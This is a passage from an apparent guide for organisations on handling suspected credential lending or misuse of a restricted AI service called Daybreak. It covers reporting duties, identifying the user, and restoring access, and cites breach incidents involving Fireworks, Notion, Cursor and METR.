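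The developer may have to act with less information than the customer. OpenAI can suspend or end Daybreak access at its sole discretion and without a refund, and the addendum doesn't promise a warning, a time limit or an appeal. Cutting off a customer this way is understandable if it is reselling access but disproportionate for one lent password, so a customer has good reason to report early and show that it has already dealt with the account. A developer that can block one user identifier or one seat has less need to suspend the whole organization.

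### Tell the developer

The addendum requires the customer to immediately report suspected unauthorized use, including use by an approved user for a purpose outside the approved work. A customer that suspects an analyst of using Daybreak for a friend's company must therefore report it, even if no one else used the account.

The duty begins when the customer "reasonably suspects" such use, but OpenAI doesn't define a reasonable suspicion. If every flag counted, the 2,000-seat organization would send 56 notices after one review, and about 40 would be wrong. Waiting for proof would contradict the word "suspects". A sensible rule is to report when the user can't explain the activity, when two signals with different causes both point to such use, or when there is any evidence of theft. The bank should ask OpenAI to confirm that it accepts this rule and should record when each suspicion arose,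 in case they later disagree about what "immediately" required.

The first notice to OpenAI can be short. In it, the bank should name the organization, project and credential, give the times with their time zone, list what it has already switched off, and ask OpenAI to keep its records. The bank can explain the cause later and shouldn't guess at it in the notice, because a wrong guess is hard to withdraw.

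Fireworks had to revise its early accounts of the breach. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that Fireworks first found no evidence of access to customers' datasets, then discovered that the intruders had reached some. Its account to another customer, the software company Notion, also changed. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, Fireworks thought on November 2 that only artificial test data was involved, warned of real customer records on November 6 and confirmed the list on November 8. Notion had already cut the connection on November 3 to protect itself, without waiting for the final answer.

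### Find out who used the account, and for what

The reviewer now has to connect the activity to a person. The bank's records may show that the second session came from a laptop assigned to a colleague, which comes close to identifying the user. If the device is unknown, the requests may help, since people mention file names, systems and projects. If the bank doesn't save requests, it may have to ask OpenAI for them.

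The analyst may admit to having lent the account, which saves days of work. People are more likely to admit it if the organization has promised in advance to treat an honest first admission mildly. The reviewer should still check the admission against the records, because a person who admits to one loan may have made several.

What the borrower did matters as much as who they were, because cancelling a credential doesn't retrieve the answers the borrower obtained with it. If the borrower asked for working exploit code, the bank has to find out where the code is now and whether anyone ran it. The answers can also expose other credentials. Inc. Russia reported that, according to the coding-tool company Cursor, an attacker obtained an access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks, then used credentials found in the exposed data to publish a malicious extension. Cursor blocked the last of this activity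 on November 1. Notion's leaked transcripts contained whatever its users had typed, and some users may have typed passwords and keys. Anyone who pasted a credential into the affected account should replace it.

### Restore or end access

If the cause was innocent, the user should get access back the same day, with an explanation. The reviewer should record the cause so that next month's trip to the same office doesn't prompt another call. If the user lent the account to a colleague with a valid need, the bank can give the colleague their own seat once they pass the usual checks. It would then reset the lender's credentials and look into why the colleague had no seat.

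Lending credentials to someone outside the organization is more serious, since OpenAI's addendum bars it. The bank should keep the account holder's access off until it knows what the outsider did, and tell OpenAI before restoring it. Anyone who sells access or uses the model to attack someone should lose access permanently.

A person who has lent a login once is more likely than average to do it again, so a new flag on that account is stronger evidence. If one in five did it again, about 91 percent of the flags from the test in the earlier example would be correct for that group. This justifies closer review for a few months but not forever, because the bank may have since removed the cause of the earlier loan.

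Restoring a system needs as much care as restoring a person's access. During its May shutdown, METR took down a public service that contained a flaw, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent researcher later found and reported it. METR believes the attackers never exploited the flaw, and they didn't try to use the service again after it came back. Before turning a project back on, a team should confirm that the old keys no longer work, that the member list matches the approved list, and that someone can explain what caused the incident.
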